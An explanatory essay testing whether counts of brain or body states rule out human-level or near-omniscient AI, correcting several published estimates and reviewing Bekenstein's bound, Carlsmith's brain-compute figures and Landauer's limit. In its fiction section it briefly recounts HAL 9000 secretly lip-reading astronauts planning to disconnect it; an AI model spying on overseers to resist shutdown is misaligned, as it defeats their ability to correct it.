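# Do hardware and information limits rule out the general AI of science fiction?

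## The claim, and the ideas needed to test it

The state-count argument is that general artificial intelligence will remain fiction because no computer could do what a living, thinking being does. A living thing has an enormous number of parts, which can be arranged in an astronomical number of ways. On this view, a computer can hold or work through only a tiny fraction of those arrangements.

Writers have long been impressed by such numbers. In *Pebble in the Sky*, Asimov (1950) had a scientist explain that the brain contains about 10^20 protein molecules, and that the number of ways to combine them is of the order of the factorial of 10^20, meaning 10^20 multiplied by every whole number below it. That is vastly more than the number of particles in the universe. But a large number does not by itself rule out machine intelligence. *An Upper Bound on the Number of Discrete States Possible*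 (Borresen and O'Brien, 2019) computed a ceiling on the number of brain states and found it far higher than the number all the transistors ever built could represent, but drew no conclusion against AI. The blog post *Information theory bogosity. Or, fun with numbers* (2017) counted the states of the DNA in a human body, estimated how many computers would be needed to match them, and concluded that general AI "in the sci-fi sense doesn't seem very possible", before adding "But I wonder."

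### Two machines from fiction

The phrase "general AI in the sci-fi sense" covers two quite different machines.

The human-level machine can do the full range of mental work that people can do. A familiar example is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL converses, plays chess, runs a spacecraft, and reports a fault that the crew cannot find. When two astronauts shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting it, HAL learns of the plan by reading their lips. Researchers call a real machine of roughly this kind artificial general intelligence (AGI).

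The near-omniscient machine can deduce or predict almost anything from little evidence. The purest case is Deep Thought, the supercomputer in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, because it needed no data, whereas HAL had to see the astronauts' lips. According to a sentence reproduced on Quotewise, a collection of quotations, Deep Thought started from "I think therefore I am" before its data banks were connected and had deduced the existence of "rice pudding and income tax" before anyone could turn it off.

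An argument could rule out a machine like Deep Thought, which can deduce almost anything, without ruling out one like HAL, which matches people. Suppose somebody proved that no device of any size could forecast the weather in a given street, to the hour, a year ahead. That would count against a machine that can predict almost anything, but not against one that matches people, because people cannot make that forecast either. More generally, a limit that applies to both brains and computers cannot show that computers fall short of brains. However, an argument that ruled out the human-level machine would presumably rule out both, since a machine able to deduce almost anything could also do what an ordinary person does.

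### States, bits and operations

A state is one complete arrangement of a system's parts at one moment, and the system's state space is the set of all its possible states. A light switch has two states, up and down. Two switches have four, three have eight, and each further switch doubles the number. A panel of 300 switches would fit on one wall of a room, and it has 2^300 states, or about 2 × 10^90. That is some twenty billion states for every atom in the observable universe, which contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

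But anyone can record the panel's state by writing a 1 for each switch that is up and a 0 for each that is down. This record is 300 digits long, and a computer would store it in 38 bytes, about as much space as a short English sentence takes.

The unit in that record is the bit, the information that settles one yes-or-no question. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), the founding paper of information theory, credited the word to J. W. Tukey and tied it to the base-2 logarithm. A number's base-2 logarithm is how many doublings it takes to reach that number from 1, so the logarithm of 8 is 3 and the logarithm of 2^300 is 300. A device with two stable positions stores one bit. N such devices have 2^N states between them, so they store N bits, which is enough to pick out any one of those states.

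Shannon had practical reasons for measuring information with a logarithm. Adding one relay to a group doubles the number of possible states but adds only 1 to the base-2 logarithm, so the logarithm grows in proportion to the amount of equipment. It also fits the intuition that two punched cards should hold twice as much as one. If capacity were the number of states, a second card would square it instead of doubling it. Two panels of 300 switches each would have about 4 × 10^180 states, although the written record of their settings would only have grown from 300 digits to 600.

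Even the logarithm can overstate how much there is to record, because it gives the right figure only when all the states are equally likely. When some are much more common than others, a good code needs fewer bits on average. Shannon's example was telegraphy, which saves time by using the shortest signal, a dot, for E, the most common English letter. If an electrician had wired the 300 switches to always move in pairs, 150 bits would be enough.

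Bits measure storage. The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as multiplying 2.5 by 0.4. A computer's speed is the number of FLOPs it performs per second, written FLOP/s, so a machine rated at 10^15 FLOP/s does a million billion operations each second. The size of a state space does not determine how many operations a task needs. For example, flipping one switch moves the panel from one of its 2 × 10^90 states to another in a single action.

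### The argument in four steps

With these terms the state-count argument can be set out so that each step is open to inspection.

1. Count the possible states of a human body or brain.
2. Convert the count into an amount of storage or computation.
3. Compare that amount with what real computers have.
4. Conclude that no machine can do what the body or brain does.

Even counting, which looks like the safest of these, depends on what the counter treats as a part and which differences the counter thinks matter. *Quantity of Variety*, a set of notes on cybernetics, describes a signaller with four lamps and an observer who can see only how many are on. The lamps have 16 configurations, or 4 bits, but the observer can distinguish only five signals (zero to four lamps on), or about 2.3 bits. In *Re: 1000 humans in a grain of salt*, a message to a mailing list, Sandberg (1998) counted 2^(10^11)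 brain states by assuming that each of some 10^11 nerve cells is either on or off, an assumption he called big and uncertain. If only the activity of whole cortical columns (small clusters of nerve cells) matters, his count fell to the order of 2^(10^9). That change of description alone cut the information a hundredfold, from 10^11 bits to 10^9. Counting molecules would give a far larger number, but that number is relevant only if thinking depends on the exact arrangement of molecules.

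The conversion is where most of the trouble lies, beginning with a plain confusion of units. Borresen and O'Brien offer an instructive slip. Treating each nerve cell as a simple on/off device, they arrive at 2^(8.6 × 10^12) states, label that number "bits", and call it massively larger than the 2.36 × 10^21 bits that Hilbert and López had estimated in 2011 for the memory of all the world's computers. But 2^(8.6 × 10^12) is a number of states. The matching number of bits is its logarithm, 8.6 × 10^12, or about 1.1 terabytes, which is some 270 million times less than the world total. (Their number of nerve cells is also about a hundred times the usual 86 billion. With the usual number, the answer is near 11 gigabytes.)

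"Storing the states" of a system can mean keeping a record of the state it is in or keeping a list of every state it could be in. For the panel of switches, the record takes 300 bits and the list takes about 6 × 10^92 bits. Nothing physical could hold the list, but it is hard to think of a task that needs it.

The record may also shrink when the parts follow a rule. The astronomer Carl Sagan's *Can We Know the Universe?* (1979) estimates that a microgram of table salt contains about 10^16 atoms, while a brain can know no more than 10^14 things, allowing one bit for each connection between nerve cells. By that count, Sagan wrote, nobody can know a grain of salt. But salt is a crystal in which sodium and chlorine alternate in a regular pattern, so "something like 10 bits" would specify the position of every atom in a perfectly pure piece. The figure of ten is loose, and a full record of a real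 crystal would have to list its defects, but a short rule still replaces nearly all of a very long list. How far brains and their surroundings resemble the crystal in this respect is an empirical question that counting states cannot answer.

If the conversion is into computation instead of storage, the question is whether a machine must enumerate the states, or go through them one by one. Enumeration is hopeless even for the 300 switches, because a machine that checked 10^18 settings every second would need about 6 × 10^64 years. For most purposes it is also unnecessary. Someone who wants all the switches down, for example, needs at most 300 flicks. An exception is a safe that opens for only one setting of the switches and gives no sign of whether a guess is close. No method beats trying settings in turn, which would take far too long. This is the worst case, meaning the hardest instance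 of a class of problems as opposed to the instances that people actually meet, and a human would fail at it just as a computer would.

A well-known objection to comparing the result with real computers is that the brain is itself a small physical device that runs on about 20 watts, so thinking cannot require as many resources as the state counts suggest. The objection has force, but it settles the matter only if a machine can leave out most of the brain's molecular detail. A brain does not have to represent its own molecules, since it simply has them. A computer that had to represent them would need resources for each one, and the total might well be absurd even though the brain itself uses little power.

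### Copying a brain and doing its work

So the conclusion depends on whether the states must be copied, and that turns on what kind of machine somebody proposes to build.

An emulation is a copy of a particular brain's inner workings at a chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a study of what such a copy would require, took the word from computing, where an emulator is a program that lets one computer behave as another. An emulator for an old games console reproduces what the console's processor and memory did, instruction by instruction, so that the original game can run on it, but it does not reproduce the voltages inside the chips. Sandberg and Bostrom write that an emulation mimics "the internal causal dynamics" of the original at a suitable level of description, and they call the choice of which properties are relevant a crucial issue. An emulation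 therefore omits most of the brain's physical states and keeps only those at or above the chosen level.

A functional equivalent does the same tasks as the original, but its inner workings may be different. A programmer who has played the old game can rewrite it from scratch for a telephone, and players may notice no difference even though nothing inside the telephone corresponds to anything inside the console. Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" in a similar sense, for a model that reproduces only the outward results. "Functional equivalent" is a broader term because it also covers systems that don't model any brain, and HAL is one as far as we can judge from the film.

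Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that an emulation would need a complete enough database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but no understanding of how the whole produces intelligence. A functional equivalent needs no such database, but somebody, or some training process, has to find another way of doing the work. The ease of copying a game doesn't guarantee that this can be done for everything people do. The number of brain states matters directly for emulation, because its logarithm, at the chosen level of detail, limits how much information the copy must hold at any one moment. It matters for a functional equivalent only if there is a separate reason to think that nothing simpler than a copy will do the job.

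Emulating a brain does not require predicting its states exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom allow that noise and chaos (the growth of tiny differences into large ones) may make an emulation diverge from the original brain. They require only that it behave within the range expected of the original under the same disturbances. A human-level machine needs to predict things like whether a colleague will be late about as well as people do, which does not require predicting how molecules move in the colleague's brain.

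A near-omniscient machine must be able to predict, and ample storage does not give it that ability. A computer in a sealed room, out of sight of the 300 switches, has more than enough space for 300 bits but cannot determine how any of the switches is set. Each yes-or-no answer it receives can at best halve the number of possibilities, so n answers can separate no more than 2^n of them, however fast the machine calculates. Deep Thought with its data banks disconnected is in nearly the same position. It might do a great deal of mathematics and infer something about its builders from its own circuits, but the same computer could easily exist whether or not its world contained rice pudding.

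## Counting the states of a human body

Two blog posts use the state-count argument to estimate how much hardware a human body or brain would require. *Information theory bogosity. Or, fun with numbers* estimates 10^18 computers for one human body. In *Think You Can Simulate A Brain?*, the statistician William Briggs (2016) estimates 10^31 transistors for a brain. Both calculations contain slips, but these are not what is wrong with the argument, because correcting them makes one of the figures larger.

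### The 2017 sum, redone

The standard computer in the 2017 post has a memory of 2^36 words of 64 bits each, or 512 gigabytes. Each word has 2^64 possible states. To count the states of the whole memory, we multiply together the numbers of states of its words, as we do for light switches. Two words have 2^64 × 2^64 states, and 2^36 words have 2^(2^42), so the memory holds 2^42 bits, about 4.4 × 10^12. The blogger instead multiplied 2^64 by the number of words and got 2^100 states. A memory with only 2^100 states would hold 100 bits, a third of what it takes to record the panel of 300 switches.

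DNA is a chain of base pairs, and each pair is one of four kinds, so it takes two bits to record. A human genome of 3 billion base pairs takes 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes, and the blogger's computer could hold more than 700 of them. The blogger allowed one bit per pair, lost three zeros on the next line, used the same faulty multiplication to include the body's 40 trillion cells, and arrived at 160 million computers by steps that are hard to follow. Storing 40 trillion separate copies of the genome would take 2.4 × 10^23 bits, about a hundred times the 2011 estimate for the memory of all the world's computers. The copies would fill about 5 × 10^10 of the blogger's computers, more than 300 times the blogger's figure.

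The blogger's protein estimate errs in the opposite direction and is too high. It multiplies 10 billion proteins per cell by the 10^8 computers already needed for the DNA, which assigns 100 million computers to each protein in a cell. A fixed number of bits per molecule makes more sense. *Information content of the brain*, a mailing-list message by hal (1999), reports that the computer scientist Ralph Merkle allowed 50 bits to record each molecule of a brain. At that rate the body's 4 × 10^23 proteins take 2 × 10^25 bits, or about 5 trillion computers. This is 200,000 times fewer than the blogger's 10^18, but still absurd. Anyone who accepts that a thinking machine must hold the full DNA and protein state of a body should therefore accept the blogger's conclusion, despite the faulty arithmetic.

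### Forty trillion copies of one text

The questionable premise is that the machine must store all this information, and in this form. The cells of a body descend from one fertilised egg and carry nearly the same DNA sequence, so the machine could store that sequence once, with a list of the differences between cells.

Most cells need no entry in that list because they have no genome to record. *The human cell count and size distribution* (Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a 70-kilogram man has about 7 trillion cells with a nucleus, which holds the genome, and about 29 trillion blood cells without one, some 80 per cent of the total. *Quantitative Aspects of the Human Cell Proteome* puts the share without a nucleus nearer 90 per cent, which would halve the results of the calculations that follow.

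The other cells differ a little because they pick up mutations throughout life. *Integrated map of somatic mosaicism across human tissues in 25 individuals* (Gordenin, Sauty and colleagues, 2026) found that single-letter changes build up at about 34 a year in blood, 32 in the frontal lobe of the brain and 111 in sun-exposed skin. If the blood figure is a rate per cell, a blood cell would have about 2,400 changes by the age of 70. This may be high, since *Clonal dynamics and somatic evolution of haematopoiesis in mouse* gives 14 to 17 a year for human blood stem cells and a little over 1,500 per cell in old age.

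Recording each change takes about 33 bits for its position among the 6 billion letters in a cell's two copies of the genome, one from each parent, and 2 bits for the new letter. With 2,400 changes in each of 7 trillion cells, the list comes to about 6 × 10^17 bits. Storing it would take about 130,000 computers, down from 5 × 10^10. Gordenin and colleagues estimate that one person accumulates more than 10^15 mutations of all kinds over a lifetime. If the total were exactly 10^15, the list would fit on about 8,000 computers.

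Even this list contains duplicates, because cells pass their mutations on to their descendants. According to *Somatic mutations and clonal evolution in normal tissues and cancer development*, a cell gains 2.4 to 3.8 mutations at the first division of the egg and 0.7 to 1.2 at each later division. A list arranged as a family tree would need to record each mutation only once.

The blogger also assumed that a brain and a body have about the same number of cells. A brain has some 86 billion nerve cells and roughly as many supporting cells, about 200 times fewer than the 36 trillion cells of the body. At the frontal-lobe rate, its list of differences fits on about 3,000 of the computers. (The sum leaves out the chemical marks that cells attach to their DNA, which also vary from cell to cell. The blogger did not count those either.)

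All of this works for DNA because cells copy it. But no two cells have their proteins in the same places, so a list of differences from a standard cell would be nearly as long as a full record.

### Proteins at every connection

Proteins are where Briggs started. He offered his estimate as weekend fun, done on one cup of coffee, and warned that there would be mistakes. His raw figures came from an essay by Robert Epstein, who argued that the brain is not a computer. The sum has four steps:

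1. There are 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, which he wrote as 10^13, and about 1,000 proteins at each. That makes 10^16 degrees of freedom, meaning quantities that can vary.
2. The rest of the nervous system, and whatever nobody has discovered yet, might bring the total to 10^20. He called this a guess.
3. Proteins move and change, which he thought might add a factor of 1,000 to a million for each, giving 10^23 to 10^26.
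4. At a billion transistors for each degree of freedom, the machine needs more than 10^31.

A reader called Leo pointed out that a hundred trillion is 10^14, but added that a factor of ten hardly matters among numbers so large. The fourth step has a bigger problem. Briggs chose a billion transistors because he supposed that an everyday processor, with 1.4 billion, could model one protein. But the third step had already split every protein into at least 1,000 degrees of freedom, so each protein ends up with a thousand processors or more instead of one. He then calculated that a single chip might have 10^31 transistors in 73 years if the number doubles every two years, but 73 is the number of doublings, which would take 146 years.

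None of this makes the machine impossible, and Briggs did not say that it did. He thought that people might have the computing power in one to three centuries. He held that the machine "still won't work" because he believed that human intellects are not wholly material. That claim needs a separate defence, since counting proteins cannot show whether it is true. If it is true, no number of transistors is enough; otherwise, the 10^31 estimate bears only on when people could build one very detailed kind of copy.

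### Details that make no difference

Merkle's count for the brain includes all its molecules, not only the proteins. As hal reports it, there are 4 × 10^25 of them, 99 per cent of them water, and recording them all at 50 bits each takes 2 × 10^27 bits. Merkle also quoted an estimate of 10^13 bits for the connections in the cerebral cortex. The two figures differ by a factor of 2 × 10^14, which hal called "embarrassingly large". Merkle deliberately overestimated the higher figure to show that a brain could be recorded even at a ridiculous level of detail.

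The count can leave out the water. Molecules in a liquid change places many billions of times a second, but a person can keep a telephone number in mind for half a minute, so the exact arrangement of the water cannot be what stores the number. Leaving out the water removes 99 per cent of the molecules but still leaves 2 × 10^25 bits, and experiments on brains are needed to find out how much of that information matters.

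Gordenin and colleagues ran four prediction models over the single-letter mutations in their samples and found that 0.25 per cent were likely to affect how a gene works. A looser test, which counts any change in a stretch of DNA with a potential function, picked out 7.9 per cent. If only such changes were kept, the brain's list of mutations would fill about 8 to 240 computers instead of 3,000. Even these changes affect the chemistry of particular cells, and presumably few of them alter what anybody thinks.

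A silicon chip is a cleaner example. One that carries a gigabyte of data stores about 10^10 bits, according to Scientific American's *Information in the Holographic Universe*. Specifying the exact condition of all its atoms and electrons at room temperature would take about 10^23 bits, which is the chip's thermodynamic entropy. The second figure is larger because it counts everything that can vary inside the transistors, while the first counts only whether each one is on or off.

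The 2017 post counted the computers in the first way and the body in the second. Counted in the second way, three such chips match the 2.4 × 10^23 bits needed to write out the DNA of every cell in a body. If a machine had to hold the molecular state of whatever it replaces, replacing one memory chip would take ten trillion memory chips. In practice it takes one, and none of its atoms need to be in the same position as in the original.

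Readers of Briggs made much the same point in the comments. When he remarked that simulating one computer takes a much larger computer, Sander van der Wal answered that it depends on the level of the simulation. A program can translate the old machine's instructions into the new one's, which takes the least work, or it can model every logic gate or even every transistor, and each step down makes the simulator bigger and slower. By analogy, simulating a brain protein by protein should be much harder than simulating it at some level above the nerve cell. He added that nobody knows how the brain works at those higher levels, which is a real difficulty but a different one from a shortage of transistors. Another reader, DAV, asked why it had to be a simulation when somebody might build a functional equivalent. A third suggested that nobody can say what hardware intelligence needs until someone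 understands what produces it, and that a smartphone might be enough.

Briggs replied that "simulate" has two senses. A simulation can be an analogy, like a weather model, which leaves out most of the atmosphere and still yields forecasts. It can also be a replacement, which would have to reproduce the whole atmosphere, and no computer can do that. His estimate concerned replacements, and he was ruling out "downloading" a person onto a chip. DAV was content with that because he wanted only a functional equivalent.

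The distinction is fair, but it means the estimate doesn't apply to a human-level machine, which could be a functional equivalent. A program can really plan a route, for example, although an analogy will never be enough for some purposes, since a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet.

### Short programs and long records

A very long record can also have a short description. The list of every setting of the 300 switches runs to 6 × 10^92 bits, but a program of a few lines could print it, given unlimited time and paper, by counting in binary from 0 to 2^300 − 1. A record's description length is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

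This idea is easy to misuse, as hal showed with the states of a brain. At 2 × 10^27 bits per state and 100 states a second, a record of 70 years of life comes to about 10^39 bits. A program of about 100 bits that only counts will eventually print a number whose digits are exactly that record. But it also prints every other string of the same length, and finding this one requires specifying its position in the output. That takes about 10^39 bits, so using the counting program saves no bits.

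A program that contains the rules by which a brain changes takes less storage than the record it replaces. It needs the rules, a starting state, and the input from the senses. hal guessed that the rules would fit in a few hundred megabytes. The message's estimate for the senses is 5 × 10^8 bits a second, fifty times the rate of a television signal, or about 10^18 bits over a lifetime. The starting state takes somewhere between 10^13 bits and Merkle's 2 × 10^27. Together, the program and its data take between 10^18 and 2 × 10^27 bits. Even the upper figure is 500 billion times smaller than the record. A machine with a camera and a microphone also does not have to store the 10^18 bits of sensory input in advance, because it can take in the world as it goes along, as people do.

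Not every record can be compressed this way. Pure noise has no description shorter than itself, and a replay of somebody's life exact to the last molecule would have to include a great deal of noise. Compression also saves only storage, because the program still has to be run.

### The most that physics allows

Somebody who wants the largest possible number need not count molecules at all. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a ceiling on the entropy S of a physical system:

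S ≤ 2πER/ħc

Here E is the system's total energy (including the energy equivalent of its mass), R is the radius of a sphere that encloses it, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, converts the result to bits.

Bekenstein recounts in *How does the entropy/information bound work?* that the formula came out of thought experiments about black holes. Suppose somebody lowers an object to the edge of a black hole and lets it fall in with as little energy as possible. The object's entropy disappears from the outside world, but its energy increases the black hole's surface area, and with it the black hole's own entropy. If the object held more entropy than the formula allows, the black hole would gain less entropy than the outside world lost, so total entropy would fall, violating the second law of thermodynamics. The bound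 applies to complete, isolated objects whose own gravity is weak, and a brain in a jar would meet those conditions closely enough.

A 1.5-kilogram brain has a total energy (mc²) of 1.35 × 10^17 joules. Its volume of about 1,260 cubic centimetres would fill a sphere with a radius of 6.7 centimetres. Multiplying the energy by the radius and 2π, then dividing by ħc (3.16 × 10^-26 joule-metres), gives 1.8 × 10^42. Dividing by ln 2 (0.693) converts this to about 2.6 × 10^42 bits, so the brain has at most 2^(2.6 × 10^42) states. A full record of that size would fill 6 × 10^29 of the blogger's computers.

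Real brains hold far less information than this bound allows. The bound is about 10^15 times Merkle's count, which already included every molecule. Nearly all of the energy in the formula comes from the mass of the atoms and plays no part in anything a brain does. The bound also covers information at every level of structure, down to quarks and whatever may lie beneath them. Scientific American notes that engineers can ignore the quarks in a car engine because they do not change state under such mild conditions, and the same must be true of the quarks in a brain.

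Bekenstein thought the bound too loose for practical uses such as limiting the capacity of a computer memory. He derived a tighter one for ordinary matter in *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems* (Bekenstein, 2014), using only the matter's thermal energy and the time a disturbance takes to cross it. The new bound is lower by a factor of roughly the speed of light divided by the typical speed of the particles. A brain is mostly water, and sound travels through it at about 1,500 metres a second, so the factor is about 200,000. That would lower the ceiling to about 10^37 bits, which is still billions of times the molecular count.

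Physicists also disagree about what the bound limits. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call the idea that it limits information in general "folklore rather than established fact", because different tasks call for different measures of information. They analyzed a case where a stationary sender signals to an accelerating receiver. The bound did not limit zero-bits, a more exotic quantum resource, unless the sender was restricted as well as the receiver. Ordinary bits did obey the bound, so this exception doesn't affect a record made of them.

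The limit on how much information a brain could hold doesn't measure how much it uses, let alone how much thinking needs. Apart from constants of nature, the formula contains only an energy and a radius. A ball of 1.5 kilograms of water has a radius of about 7.1 centimetres, so its limit is about 2.7 × 10^42 bits, slightly above the brain's. A laptop of the same weight has a higher limit, about 7 × 10^42 bits, because the sphere needed to enclose it is larger, with a radius of perhaps 18 centimetres.

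## How much computation the brain performs

A defender of the state-count argument could argue instead that a machine able to store everything that matters about a brain might still be far too slow to do what the brain does. The number of possible brain states doesn't determine the speed required, because a brain enters only a tiny fraction of them. Sandberg counted 2^(10^11) states, but a brain that entered a new one every millisecond would pass through only about 2 × 10^12 in 70 years. Finding the required speed means estimating how much computation a brain performs each second.

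In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) tried four ways of estimating the answer. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might match people. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts, but warned that they were not a representative sample and probably leaned towards low figures.

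Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for any mental task that a human brain can do, such as reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* as well as an average reviewer does, within a week. Only the inputs and outputs count, so the machine doesn't have to work the way the brain does. His answer is an amount that suffices, which may be well above the minimum because a more efficient design than the brain's might need less. He also assumed that the machine has all the memory and internal wiring it needs, and set aside quantum theories of the brain.

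### Counting the signals between nerve cells

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's own machinery. Modelling all of it would take a huge amount, but he argues that a process inside a nerve cell can affect how well a person does a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore ignore or summarize everything else in the cell.

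A nerve cell, or neuron, receives most of its signals on branching fibres called dendrites. If the voltage across its outer membrane rises past a threshold, the cell fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike along another fibre, the axon, to its synapses. There the spike can release chemicals that push the next cell's voltage up or down. A synapse's weight is the expected size of that push.

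The central sum multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes that reach each one per second, and then by the number of FLOPs it takes to model what one spike does:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 10^13 | 10^15 |
| FLOPs per spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 10^13 | 10^17 |

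The number of synapses comes from a textbook figure of 1,000 to 10,000 for each of roughly 10^11 neurons. The average firing rate is lower than many earlier writers assumed. Some used 100 spikes a second. Certain neurons can fire faster than that, but the brain does not have enough energy to sustain it as an average. In a 2003 study that Carlsmith relies on, Lennie calculated from the energy each spike uses that neurons in the cortex fire about 0.16 times a second on average. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body does. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but they may over-represent the most active cells.

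One FLOP per spike is enough if the model only adds the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage each time a spike arrives. This addition doesn't need the precision of a standard FLOP, which works on 32-bit numbers. Studies estimate that a synapse's weight holds between a fraction of a bit and about five bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough.

Real synapses are more complicated than this. They release their chemicals only some of the time, and the current they let through takes a few milliseconds to rise and fade. Sarpeshkar estimated in 2010 that the rise and fade alone would take 40 FLOPs per spike. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 covers that and leaves some room for other complications.

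The sum so far omits the computation needed to determine whether the receiving neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a model may have to recalculate each neuron's state a thousand times a second, whereas it has to update a synapse only when a spike arrives. The more frequent updates make up for the smaller number of neurons.

How much computation each recalculation takes depends on the model. The units in many artificial neural networks add up their inputs and output zero if the total is negative. The Izhikevich model uses two equations to reproduce many of the firing patterns of real cells. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model calculates the flow of different ions through the cell membrane.

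| Model of a neuron | FLOPs per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of an artificial network | 1 | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 120 | 10,000 | about 10^17 |

For the artificial unit, the FLOP covers only the final step, because the estimate for synapses already includes the additions. Carlsmith thinks a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron would be more detailed than necessary to match what people can do, so he uses it as the high end. The range for firing then matches the range for synapses, partly by design, since he admits he did not work out the parts independently.

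Learning requires more computation because experience changes the weights. Carlsmith allows at most another 100 FLOPs per spike for it. The simplest learning rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on either side of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the standard way of training artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run one. Modelling the growth of new connections should take little computation because it is so slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of the small spines on dendrites appeared or disappeared over two weeks. But nobody knows how the brain learns. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Carlsmith that it might be adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses.

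Brains also signal through slowly spreading chemicals, supporting cells, electric fields and perhaps blood flow. Carlsmith adds nothing to his total for these because most are slower or less precisely aimed than spikes. For example, a nerve ending may need some 400 spikes to release one packet of neuropeptides, large signalling molecules that drift between cells. Electrical synapses, which join two cells directly, are harder to dismiss because they pass signals in a fraction of a millisecond, and a model might have to update them at every step. At a thousand steps a second, they would dominate the total unless they were about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to treat them as minor.

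Adding the estimates for synapses, firing and learning gives 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith rounds this to 10^13 to 10^17 because the inputs are too rough to justify the factor of three.

The range would be much higher without the assumption that an idle synapse requires no computation. A model that updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update.

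Nobody has checked the calculation by building a working model of a brain, even a very small one. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and a shortage of FLOPs did not seem to be the main obstacle.

Better data might not be enough either. In 2017, Jonas and Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a simulated 6502, an old microprocessor whose every part they could observe and manipulate. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. Methods that fail on a chip people designed are a weak guide to which details of a neuron a model can leave out.

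### Scaling up from a part that machines can imitate

The functional method doesn't require researchers to decide which details of the brain matter. They take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measure how much computing power the computer needs, and scale that figure up to the size of the whole brain.

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. He assumed that the retina's job is to detect edges and motion, which takes a computer about 10^9 calculations a second. The brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. That puts the brain at 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second.

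But the retina does more than Moravec assumed. For instance, it anticipates motion and signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the longer work, also considers artificial networks that predict the spikes leaving the retina. He estimates, with little confidence, that such networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Estimates for the brain based on the retina therefore range from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s. The networks may use much more computation than the task requires, and the retina is not typical of the brain, since it is more specialized and less able to change with experience.

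The visual cortex, which processes signals from the retina, gives a second estimate. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts pictures into categories, uses about 10^9 FLOPs per picture. People can recognize about ten pictures a second, so the program would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match that rate. Carlsmith supposes that it would need 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, to sort pictures as well as a person does. He also supposes that this task occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex, which has perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. On these assumptions, the task uses 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain, and the whole brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

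Carlsmith calls the 1 per cent and the factor of 100 "very made-up". More and less generous guesses give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, so the agreement with the mechanistic range is weak evidence. He notes, though, that only rather extreme guesses would put the result far above 10^17.

### What 20 watts allows

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 400 kilocalories a day. The usual reply to the state-count argument relies on this fact, and a law of physics lets us quantify that reply. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy.

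Suppose that a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. It has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. To erase the cell is to set it to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves it with one possible state and an entropy of zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy by absorbing heat equal to T times the gain. The energy E needed to erase one bit is therefore

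E ≥ kT ln 2

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Twenty watts is 20 joules a second, which pays for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. (Carlsmith quotes a 2016 calculation by Sandberg that arrived at 1.6 × 10^22, but it put the cost of an erasure at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, less than half of what the formula gives.)

Ordinary computers erase bits as they calculate. If each FLOP erased one bit, an ideal computer using as much power as the brain could perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith lowers this estimate to about 10^21 for 8-bit FLOPs, and to about 10^19 if multiplication circuits work as they do today.

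Matching a brain could take more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, because Landauer's limit applies only to erasures, and a calculation can largely avoid them. A computer that replaces 3 and 5 with their sum loses information, because 8 could also have come from 2 and 6. If it keeps the 3 alongside the 8, it loses nothing, because subtraction recovers the 5. The limit then sets no minimum energy for the addition. In theory, a machine with some extra memory and time can do arbitrarily complicated calculations with very few erasures. A natural process can also use little energy but take many FLOPs to simulate. A planet loses almost no energy as it orbits its star, yet a computer that traces the orbit performs FLOPs at every step.

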